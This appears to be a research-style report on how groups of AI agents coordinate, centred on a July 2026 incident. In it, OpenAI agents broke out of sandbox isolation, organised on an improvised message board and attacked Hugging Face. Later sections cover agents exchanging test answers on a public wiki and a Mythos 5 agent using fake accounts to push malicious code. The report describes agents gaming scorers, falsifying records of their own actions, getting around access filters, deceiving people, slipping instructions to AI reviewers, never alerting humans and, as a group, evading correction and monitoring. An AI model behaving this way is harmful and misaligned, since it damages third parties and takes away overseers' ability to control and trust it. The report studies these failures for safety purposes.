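Cobben and colleagues also tested whether adding a sentence to the prompt would improve outcomes. The most effective sentence said that a trusted mediator had recommended a particular action. Across six models, it raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 points from a baseline of 62%. Because the sentence named the action, some of the gain may come from models simply following advice. A sentence about a binding contract raised the rate by only 3 points.

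### Strategy or habit

The contract helped so little partly because it made results much worse in one game, chicken. In chicken, each side does best by going straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is when neither swerves. Models often went straight when they read in the prompt that the other side was going to swerve. The share of games in which both went straight rose from 6% to 26% if the other side had sent a message and to 38% if there was a contract. The models were clearly acting strategically, since they changed their choice based on what they had learned about the other side. But each copy received the same information about the other and drew the same conclusion, so both went straight.

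The similarity experiment by Kundu and colleagues shows most clearly how models reason about a partner that may be like them. As the similarity score rose, models more often reasoned that a similar player would choose as they did, so cooperating would bring a higher payoff. The share of answers with this reasoning reached 96% in some cases. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and calculated the average payoff much as in the earlier near-copy example. GPT models tended to treat the other player's choice as separate from their own, so they defected even when the score was 100%.

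In this reasoning, the models showed little concern for the other player's welfare. They cooperated because they expected to benefit, whereas the cooperation in the weapons stories seems to have depended on what was at stake for other people. An overseer who saw only the choices could not tell these motives apart, but they would lead to different behaviour when cooperating harms people outside the game, as in a cartel.

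The truces and tournaments also involved strategy, because the agents changed course after learning what the others were trying to do. Some of the sabotage did too, since disguising a program only helps if a rival is looking for it. The agents chose the branch names and story titles out of habit rather than strategy.

The job queue, the simultaneous defections and the prices that agents matched to the penny without a private channel could each come from agents responding to one another or from shared habit. Researchers could settle these cases by telling some agents that the others are copies, or by replacing half the group with a different model and telling the rest. If the agents who were told then behaved differently, they had been responding to the others. Otherwise, the similarity was probably just habit.

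## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them formed a working group, and about 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was not a planned experiment, so there is no comparison group to help separate strategy from habit. But the agents left tens of thousands of messages and a written record of their reasoning, which show in unusual detail how a large group organised itself.

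Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26, 2026. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The other account, OpenAI's own technical report, covers the models' training and the damage to Hugging Face.

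### Tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the data any other way. Starting on July 7, researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Many ran for several days.

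Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

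About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Both models had reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure the most they could do. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. In early tests after the incident, adding the instructions and software from those products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how released products behave.

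The sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software. All the agents used the same copy, so they could see traces of each other's activity. They could also create folders there and write short messages in the folder names. Agents had improvised message boards in the store since May, during training, but at first they left their notes in files. OpenAI wiped the most recent board on July 6, when it replaced the store after an outage.

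### A request for help

Late on July 8, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible. It had noticed the other agents, and it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask them for ideas. The message was a few words with almost no context, but others understood it immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, already shared much of the context they needed. Copies in Tan and colleagues' quiz game relied on a similar advantage when they guessed each other's page titles. The agents in the July incident had an easier job because they could list the store's folders.

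Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. When one agent found the folders, it wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Agents in the same test had started another board about five hours before this one, but the newer board soon became far more popular. Its users began every message with the same two letters, which put their messages at the top of the list that agents usually saw.

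According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents' existing answers would have earned full marks. Much of what the group did over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, came from this mistake. Agents also tried to mislead the automated scorer and altered some records of their own actions.

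By July 13, the board held over 70,000 messages and files from that week. The investigators sorted them by patterns in the text, so the counts are rough.

| Type of message | Number, July 7 to 13 |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

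About a quarter of these were questions or requests. Agents in the hidden-profile tests rarely asked what the others knew, and their groups did badly as a result. Agents on the board may have asked more because they knew they were stuck, whereas agents in those tests had no sign that they were missing a fact.

### Coordinators, recruiters and rules

About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task joined the board. Its much larger budget let it work for longer, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The newcomer decided to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originally came from the newcomer.

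The coordinator still ran only part of the group. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11, as other coordinators became more active. Agents with identical tasks also formed their own small teams.

The group developed rules for sharing equipment and files. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and only an item's "owner" was supposed to change it. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate with a spare copy considered whether breaking the ownership rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

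At other times the rules did little. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another was alarmed to find that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD. Nobody could punish an agent for breaking a rule, but most of the rules prevented accidents that would hurt everyone, such as two agents overwriting the same file. An agent has good reason to follow such a rule once it expects others to, as a hunter does in the stag hunt.

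The agents' personal mailboxes offer some evidence about strategy and habit. Two agents invented them about five hours apart, apparently independently, which looks like a shared habit. The first mailbox never received a message. The second agent made its mailbox because the main list had become too long, and told others how to use it. Another agent was clearly responding to what others had done when, hours later, it looked at a mailbox, reasoned that it would be easier to read than the main list, and made its own.

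Agents also had to work out who was sending each message, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began adding digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Nor can a reader tell from a signature whether the sender will keep its promises, which was the harder problem in the early theory of agreements between programs.

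### Experiments that could end an agent's run

The agents could answer some questions only by risking their own tasks. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could not learn from what happened next. It could leave behind a program that reported to the board, but setting one up did nothing for the agent's own score, and a mistake could make the agent fail its task. Other experiments could crash an agent's sandbox or disable the program it needed for its task.

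The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers. These recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to take part. In an early case on July 9, one such agent agreed to test whether it could trigger a restart of its sandbox. It announced the experiment and then went silent, and its record ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed growing concern, decided that it was gone for good, and told everyone not to repeat the test.

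Later volunteers knew what they were risking. One agent got permission to go ahead on the condition that it accept "permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent told the reluctant one that it had nothing to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have run the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

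Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, because they thought their tasks were impossible or that they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 others. Volunteering would lose the agent 0.05 expected passes and gain the others three. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that valued another's success at more than a sixtieth of its own would volunteer, so even very weak concern for the others would be enough.

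Some agents did put their own task first. The agent that first suggested leaving reporting programs behind prepared its own, then decided that the risk of failing outweighed what the others would learn. It deleted the program minutes before submitting its work.

Groups that share their results are open to free riding, in which members take the benefits and leave the work to others. The investigators didn't notice any agent using everyone's discoveries while working only on its own task, or trying to get others to work on that task. Agents preferred work that would also help them, and a few stuck to their own tasks, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades, such as two agents agreeing to watch over each other's work, were rare.

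This finding should be treated with caution because none of the investigators' twelve systematic searches of the agents' records looked for free riding, though one looked for help that didn't benefit the helper. The agents also had less reason to free ride than players in a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheat that worked for everyone would work for the agent that found it, and telling others about it took almost no effort. The risky experiments are much stronger evidence that agents would make sacrifices to help the group.

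### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the group's search for information about the scorer. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset that might be useful, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent found and posted working logins that their owners had exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to get private information out of Hugging Face's servers. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects.

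The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% during the day, though some took part only briefly. These percentages cover 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Counting later arrivals, about 700 agents took part. They divided the work into what they called lanes, and new coordinators assigned agents to these lanes. The coordinator from July 9 played only a small part and seems to have lost interest when the attack turned up nothing it could use.

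These percentages describe a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the great majority never appeared on the board. Most of those that did had impossible tasks and had already started looking for a way to cheat. The percentages show that agents on the board rarely stayed out of the attack, but we can't infer from them how many of the others would have joined if they had found the board.

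The investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons that appeared in their reasoning. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts, in private data | 89 |
| Getting logins or equipment that the group could share | 66 |
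| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in its task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, so most probably joined without anyone telling them to. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something worth sharing. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully. Researchers have since tested several competing explanations for why agents joined.

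According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained internal passwords and keys. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. OpenAI describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. The agents found little that helped them with the scorer.

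At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. A week later, OpenAI first found evidence that its own agents might be responsible.

The agents attacked within hours of finding a way in, unlike the systems in Hubinger's argument, which wait. Waiting would have gained the agents little, because each had a limited budget and was trying to score well on a task that would soon end. The incident is therefore little evidence of whether systems with lasting aims would wait.

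### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. The clearest case is the discovery of part of the command that started the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so an agent working alone could never have used what it learned from that step. On the board, about a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare its experiment. After that volunteer submitted its work and stopped, the beginning of the command appeared on the board, and later agents used it to plan better experiments.

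The board also preserved knowledge when agents stopped or lost their recent memory. Sandboxes sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent would have seen too few restarts to find a pattern, so the agents pooled their reports. They first blamed sandboxes running out of memory, then dropped this explanation when others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon showed that it was wrong. Eventually an agent built a system to record restarts automatically, which seems to have revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked.

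In the attack, one agent found both the logins and the first way in, a second repeated the method and posted it, and a third was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The later agents could start from what the earlier ones had shared. This must have saved time, but one agent might have been able to take every step given long enough. As in Anthropic's search for software flaws, nobody compared the group with separate agents that had the same total budget.

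The group never reached its main goal in the period the investigators studied. It found no general way past the check it imagined, and nobody on the board discovered that the check didn't exist. Pooling information helped the agents correct their ideas about restarts, where new evidence kept arriving, but not a belief that nearly all of them had taken from the same paper. The investigators couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

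### Scope, ethics and peers

Much of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. This text doesn't establish what, if anything, an agent felt. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses words such as "believed" only to report what the reasoning contains, and this section does the same.

Agents often recognised that they were doing something their developers had not intended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." In the records that the investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was part of its task. Another agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

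Ethical concerns sometimes limited what agents did. One agent gained access that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided not to do either, but it kept using its stolen login. Another could have emailed a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked on the board for consent or a veto, and it complied when another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The vetoing agent had the same handle as the one that found the Hugging Face logins, so apparently the same agent objected to manipulating a person but helped break into the company.

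Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and decided to stay away for that reason. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack, but they may have been busy with something else. None of the twelve searches looked for refusals, so other agents may also have refused.

In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no obvious way to report, since no user was present, and didn't look for one. One that had recognised a serious security breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few raised their concerns with other agents on the message board instead. One of these had seen a private key in some logs and posted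 an urgent call to contain the problem.

### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. On their first two visits they had records from at most 285 agents, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To test whether it was complete, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. They succeeded with 99 and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

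The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them but couldn't rule that out. They checked quotations and examples where they could. The main outline of the incident, including the number of messages and the damage to Hugging Face, doesn't rest on the model's judgement alone, but the counts of motives and of agents that considered telling a person depend on it much more.

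OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the rest of the reasoning is paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators when making some editorial decisions.

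The investigation focused on July 7 to 13. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not run new tests on the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Without the model, nobody can rerun the events with one condition changed, such as removing the impossible tasks. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) therefore recreates the first step, an agent's decision to start using a message board, in a test environment.

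## Why agents joined in: explanations tested in 2026

The records of the July attack can't show whether the message board changed the agents that used it or just brought together agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Two other cases from 2026 help answer this, because one involved much milder cheating and the other mostly involved a different developer's model.

### Test answers on an abandoned wiki

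In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for each other on DseWiki, a German programming site that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the notes and published its findings on September 4. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose these names themselves, as Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine*, so nobody knows how many agents there were. OpenAI later acknowledged, in a statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the agents were its own and had written to several sites.

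The agents were doing web research with a time limit, and OpenAI meant them only to read the internet. Its filter blocked most attempts to send data but let agents fetch pages, which is normally harmless. But the wiki's software, which is more than 20 years old, accepts edits through the same kind of request. In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) infers from the messages that agents left each other answers so they could finish in time. They also shared ways around the limits on their internet access.

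A moderator cleaned up the site on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. On June 19, they noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with titles that started with ZZZ. The edits stopped three days later, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. There was another short burst of edits, on a different topic, in early July. Volunteers have since found more sites where agents gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

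### Mythos 5 on GitHub

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took them in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Sol in 1 of its 35.

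In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The project never accepted the code.

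The agents in this case coordinated much less than the July group did, but they did so across separate runs that the institute had not connected. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

### Is a group worse than its members?

One agent did most of the work in the attempt to plant malicious code, so serious misbehaviour doesn't require a group, though there is some evidence that groups make it more common. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did on its own. Many of the agents in July joined because they were looking for a way to cheat. Agents in an experiment like this don't, so the result suggests that being in an organisation can itself affect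 how agents behave.

A group can also do harm without any member behaving worse than it would alone. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for espionage by splitting the operation into steps that looked harmless and giving them to separate agents. An agent that would have refused the whole operation had little reason to refuse its small part. The hackers had planned the harm, and using a group of agents only made it harder for the agents and Anthropic's monitoring to recognise.

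Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, and still form a group that isn't. This could happen if every agent stops when a person tells it to, but also picks up any unfinished work it finds. If an overseer stops 20 agents an hour while the group brings in 30 new ones, who take over the abandoned work, the group grows by 240 agents in a day even though every agent obeys.

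Voting can have the same effect. Suppose five agents decide by majority whether to continue, and all of them want to. If an overseer corrects two of them and both change their votes, the group still continues by three votes to two. To stop either group, the overseer has to act on what connects the agents, for instance by closing their message board or withdrawing the task from all of them at once.

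### Four explanations

The four main explanations for why an agent would join a group that is breaking the rules make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training taught agents to take work from other agents | A version of the model without this training would join less often |
| Ideas spread from one agent to another | Agents that can't see the others' messages would misbehave less |
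| Similar agents react in the same way to the same situation | Agents in that situation would misbehave about as often alone |
| Only agents already looking for a way to cheat find the group | Agents chosen at random and shown the board would mostly stay out |

More than one of these explanations can be true. An agent might find the board because it was looking for a way to cheat, then do something there that it would never have thought of alone.

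### Training agents to take work from each other

Developers train some models to work as subagents, which carry out jobs for a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to each other. The agents may therefore have treated a request on the message board as an instruction, even though it came from another agent rather than their user.

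This explanation fits how agents accepted assignments and passed them on. It explains the attack itself less well, because only a quarter of the agents in the investigators' sample mentioned an assignment as a reason for joining. On the wiki, agents used answers that others had left, which doesn't require deference.

The GitHub case shows that agents from another developer will also coordinate without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training and would like the company to confirm it. The cause matters because a developer could change one type of training fairly easily, but the habit will be much harder to remove if agents have learned from many kinds of task that other agents are useful for getting a high score.

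Training may also have led agents to the wiki. Willison suggests that if the agents were in training, those that used the wiki would have scored better, and training would have made later agents more likely to go there. This would explain how so many agents found such an obscure site. But the Nightingale Collective could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test, and a test would not have changed the model.

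The most direct test of this explanation would be to train two versions of one model, only one of them on subagent tasks, and give both access to a message board. OpenAI has locked away the internal model from July, but a developer could run the test on another model.

### Ideas that spread

In July, techniques clearly spread from agent to agent. One made an agent's record show a different command from the one it had run. The agents that developed it posted it on the board, and at least 96 of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied, about 7%, eventually used it. Most of those agents probably would not have invented it themselves, because developing it took several rounds of improvement and a way of breaking out of a closed-off part of the system. The uses that the investigators found were small tests, though they may have missed more careful ones.

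It's harder to show that willingness to break rules spread too. Agents that arrived during the attack on Hugging Face joined very quickly, and at least one said it continued partly because its peers were taking part. But the board also contained working logins and a method for getting in. If an agent joined an hour after reading the method, its peers may have persuaded it, or it may already have been willing and lacked only the means.

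False beliefs can spread in the same way. Simon, who studied how people communicate in disasters before turning to AI agents, notes that crowds often correct rumours when they can check them and pass them on when they can't. The July agents could use digital signatures to check who had sent a message, but not whether it was true, and the group kept working around a check that didn't exist. Simon concludes that a group can coordinate well, hold accurate beliefs or stay within authorised limits without doing the other two.

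Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. Anderson suspects this may be partly because real spread is hard to imitate. Many ideas fail to spread in a large group, and researchers may not be able to guess in advance which ones will succeed. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied spread through subliminal associations, in which innocent-looking text influences the model that reads it. A filter for harmful content would have much more trouble catching such text.

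### The same reaction to the same situation

If copies of a model share a tendency to break rules when they are stuck, many of them will do so without any influence from the others. The best evidence for this is in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the GitHub attack with one agent at a time. They started from the notes Mythos 5 had written to summarise its work just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator answered the agent's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

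In some runs the researchers let the agent carry on with its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer. When asked, Mythos 5 with about four additions answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when working on the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

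Six of the seven models in this experiment, two of them from OpenAI, often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they would have said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. More broadly, Anthropic suggests that better training may have improved the newer models, but the institute can't rule out that they behave well because they recognise a test, XenoSpectrum reports.

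The separate runs in July 2026 were also similar. Anthropic examined eight other runs in which Mythos 5 had gone out of scope. In six, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test, and in five it tried to slip instructions to AI systems that might review its code. Some of these agents could have seen messages from earlier ones on GitHub, but a shared tendency to act this way would produce this much repetition.

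The agents' tasks also mattered. The institute had accidentally given some agents instructions that forbade the only intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. In July, most of the agents on OpenAI's message board had tasks that no model had ever solved. But impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, because some of the institute's agents went out of scope even when their instructions were correct.

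The Nightingale Collective found the wiki partly by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which old forums and wikis would accept edits through a page request. Kimi listed this wiki's software second among wikis. Two unrelated models looking for the same thing had arrived at the same software, so it may be something of a focal point. That doesn't explain why the agents chose this site over others that use the same software.

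Simon warns against reading too much into parallel inventions like the mailboxes in July. Agents with similar instructions, tools and training may find the same solution whatever their underlying tendencies. Similarly, when phone networks fail in a disaster, people gather and organise on whatever channel still works, even though they have not all had the same training. The wiki and the July group also came from the same developer, so neither independently confirms the other.

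### Correlated failure

A shared tendency is dangerous even if the agents never communicate, because many of them can go wrong at once. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, about 10 will misbehave each day, and almost never more than 25. But if the cause is something they all encounter on 1% of days, such as a strange file in a shared code repository, all 1,000 will misbehave on those days and none on the rest. The average is still 10 a day, but a developer that has prepared for 10 or 20 will not be ready for 1,000 at once.

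Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this risk because they look mainly for models with lasting aims. A developer that has shown convincingly that its model doesn't carry a hidden goal from one task to the next still knows little about what happens when a thousand copies meet the same trigger in the middle of their tasks. Anderson considers such failures serious, but less dangerous than a deliberate plot by systems waiting for their chance.

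The replays suggest that copies would also be poor at correcting one another. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, all supporting the conclusion that the person wasn't real. If another copy finds the same bad argument convincing, asking it for a second opinion won't help much.

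An agent that stopped to ask its peers whether an attack would hurt anyone might get a better answer than it would reach alone, but nobody has tested this in a group. Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer when asked directly whether an attack would hurt a real person. But the models in the replays mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

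Monitoring has the same weakness if the monitor is another copy of the model. Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail 1% of the time. They fail together once in 10,000 cases if their failures are unrelated, but once in 100 if the same trigger causes both. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family.

### Agents that were already looking for a way to cheat

A message board can be full of misbehaving agents even if it changed none of them, because agents already inclined to misbehave may be the ones that find it. Suppose OpenAI launched 30,000 agents in July, and 4% of them, or 1,200, would try to cheat with or without the board. If only those 1,200 found it, all the agents on the board would be cheats and none of the others would be. On the real board, about 700 of the 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but it would be only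 about 2% of the supposed 30,000.

Anderson suggests that agents already looking for a way to cheat may also have been easier to influence, because what they read on the board helped justify what they were doing. This could explain why there is no sign that any of them tried to report or stop the group. The agents on the wiki were self-selected too, since they had to look for a site that would accept edits through their restricted connection.

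Selection explains which agents came to the board better than it explains what they did next, since the July agents had set out to cheat on a test, not to break into a company. Some of them might have attacked Hugging Face alone if they had thought of it, as Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. But they got both the idea and the means from others on the board.

Most plausibly, similar agents got stuck, looked for a way out and found each other, and the board then made much larger attacks possible. Subagent training probably made them more willing to help once they were on the board. It is unclear how much the board also weakened their restraint. Researchers could test this by choosing agents at random, including some with solvable tasks, and showing half of them the board. If the agents with solvable tasks also joined in, selection would be a much weaker explanation.

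### Do groups drift towards more ambitious goals?

Anderson, building loosely on a post by Hu and Mallen, expects that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they start from, because of how groups form, change and survive. Groups with only small aims might be a nuisance but would rarely cause a catastrophe.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access than it has, so it has more reason to recruit others. The July agents did look for help mainly after getting stuck. Anderson argues that as models improve, they will get stuck less often on modest tasks, and the agents that still need help will be those attempting the most. But the July agents got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and more capable agents couldn't have completed them either. The wiki agents were trying to finish their research on time. As long as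 developers set impossible tasks and tight deadlines, agents will have reasons to form groups to pursue even modest goals.

Goals might also change once a group exists. Suppose 99 agents have a modest goal and one has an ambitious goal. Each agent with the modest goal wins over one newcomer a day, while each agent with the ambitious goal wins over three because it makes three times as many attempts. After a week, more than half the group has the ambitious goal. But if newcomers are only a third as likely to accept the ambitious goal on each attempt, both goals spread at the same rate and the ambitious one stays at 1%. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more easily per attempt.

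So far the evidence is mostly against this kind of drift. The July group kept trying to pass its test for as long as the investigators followed it, and the wiki agents kept swapping answers and ways round their restrictions. A few days may be too short for goals to change, however. A group can also become much more dangerous while its goal stays the same. The July group's methods grew in scale from asking for ideas to attacking another company, and towards the end of the week it also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store.

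Finally, anything that shuts groups down will leave the most persistent ones. OpenAI wiped an early message board without noticing it, and agents later built another. The wiki agents made backups when a moderator deleted their pages. Both groups were persistent, but that doesn't mean they were ambitious, since the wiki agents were trying to save answers to a research test. Anderson adds that future models will be trained on accounts of these incidents, which might make them slightly more likely to form groups. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency with each generation.

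## What overseers learned from coordinated agents, and when

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages for almost ten weeks before the company connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. In that time, staff came across the agents' message boards at least twice and let the work continue. The agents' coordination produced plenty of evidence of what they could do, but also made it hard to interpret.

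### How coordination reveals ability

Watching a group of agents can reveal abilities that tests of single agents miss. For example, Anthropic's coordinating agents found 266 software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents had some impossible targets, programs in which the specified flaw didn't work. They rewrote many of these programs so that it would, and apparently got the altered versions into OpenAI's software store. Wijk and colleagues doubt that an agent working alone could have done this. They never saw the agents get the store to deliver an altered program in place of the original.

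A later group of agents can also use what an earlier group learned. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. A test that starts every agent in a clean environment can't measure this benefit.

Agents that work together also have to explain to each other what they are doing. The agents on the July board wrote requests, assignments and results that others could follow. The investigators reconstructed the group's projects by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

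Large groups are also more likely to trigger security alerts. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per day of triggering one. A lone agent would do so about every 1,000 days, but a group of 1,200 would have a 70% chance of triggering at least one alert on any given day. Alerts help only if staff understand them. If they recognise the problem behind one alert in ten, the daily chance of discovery falls to 11%.

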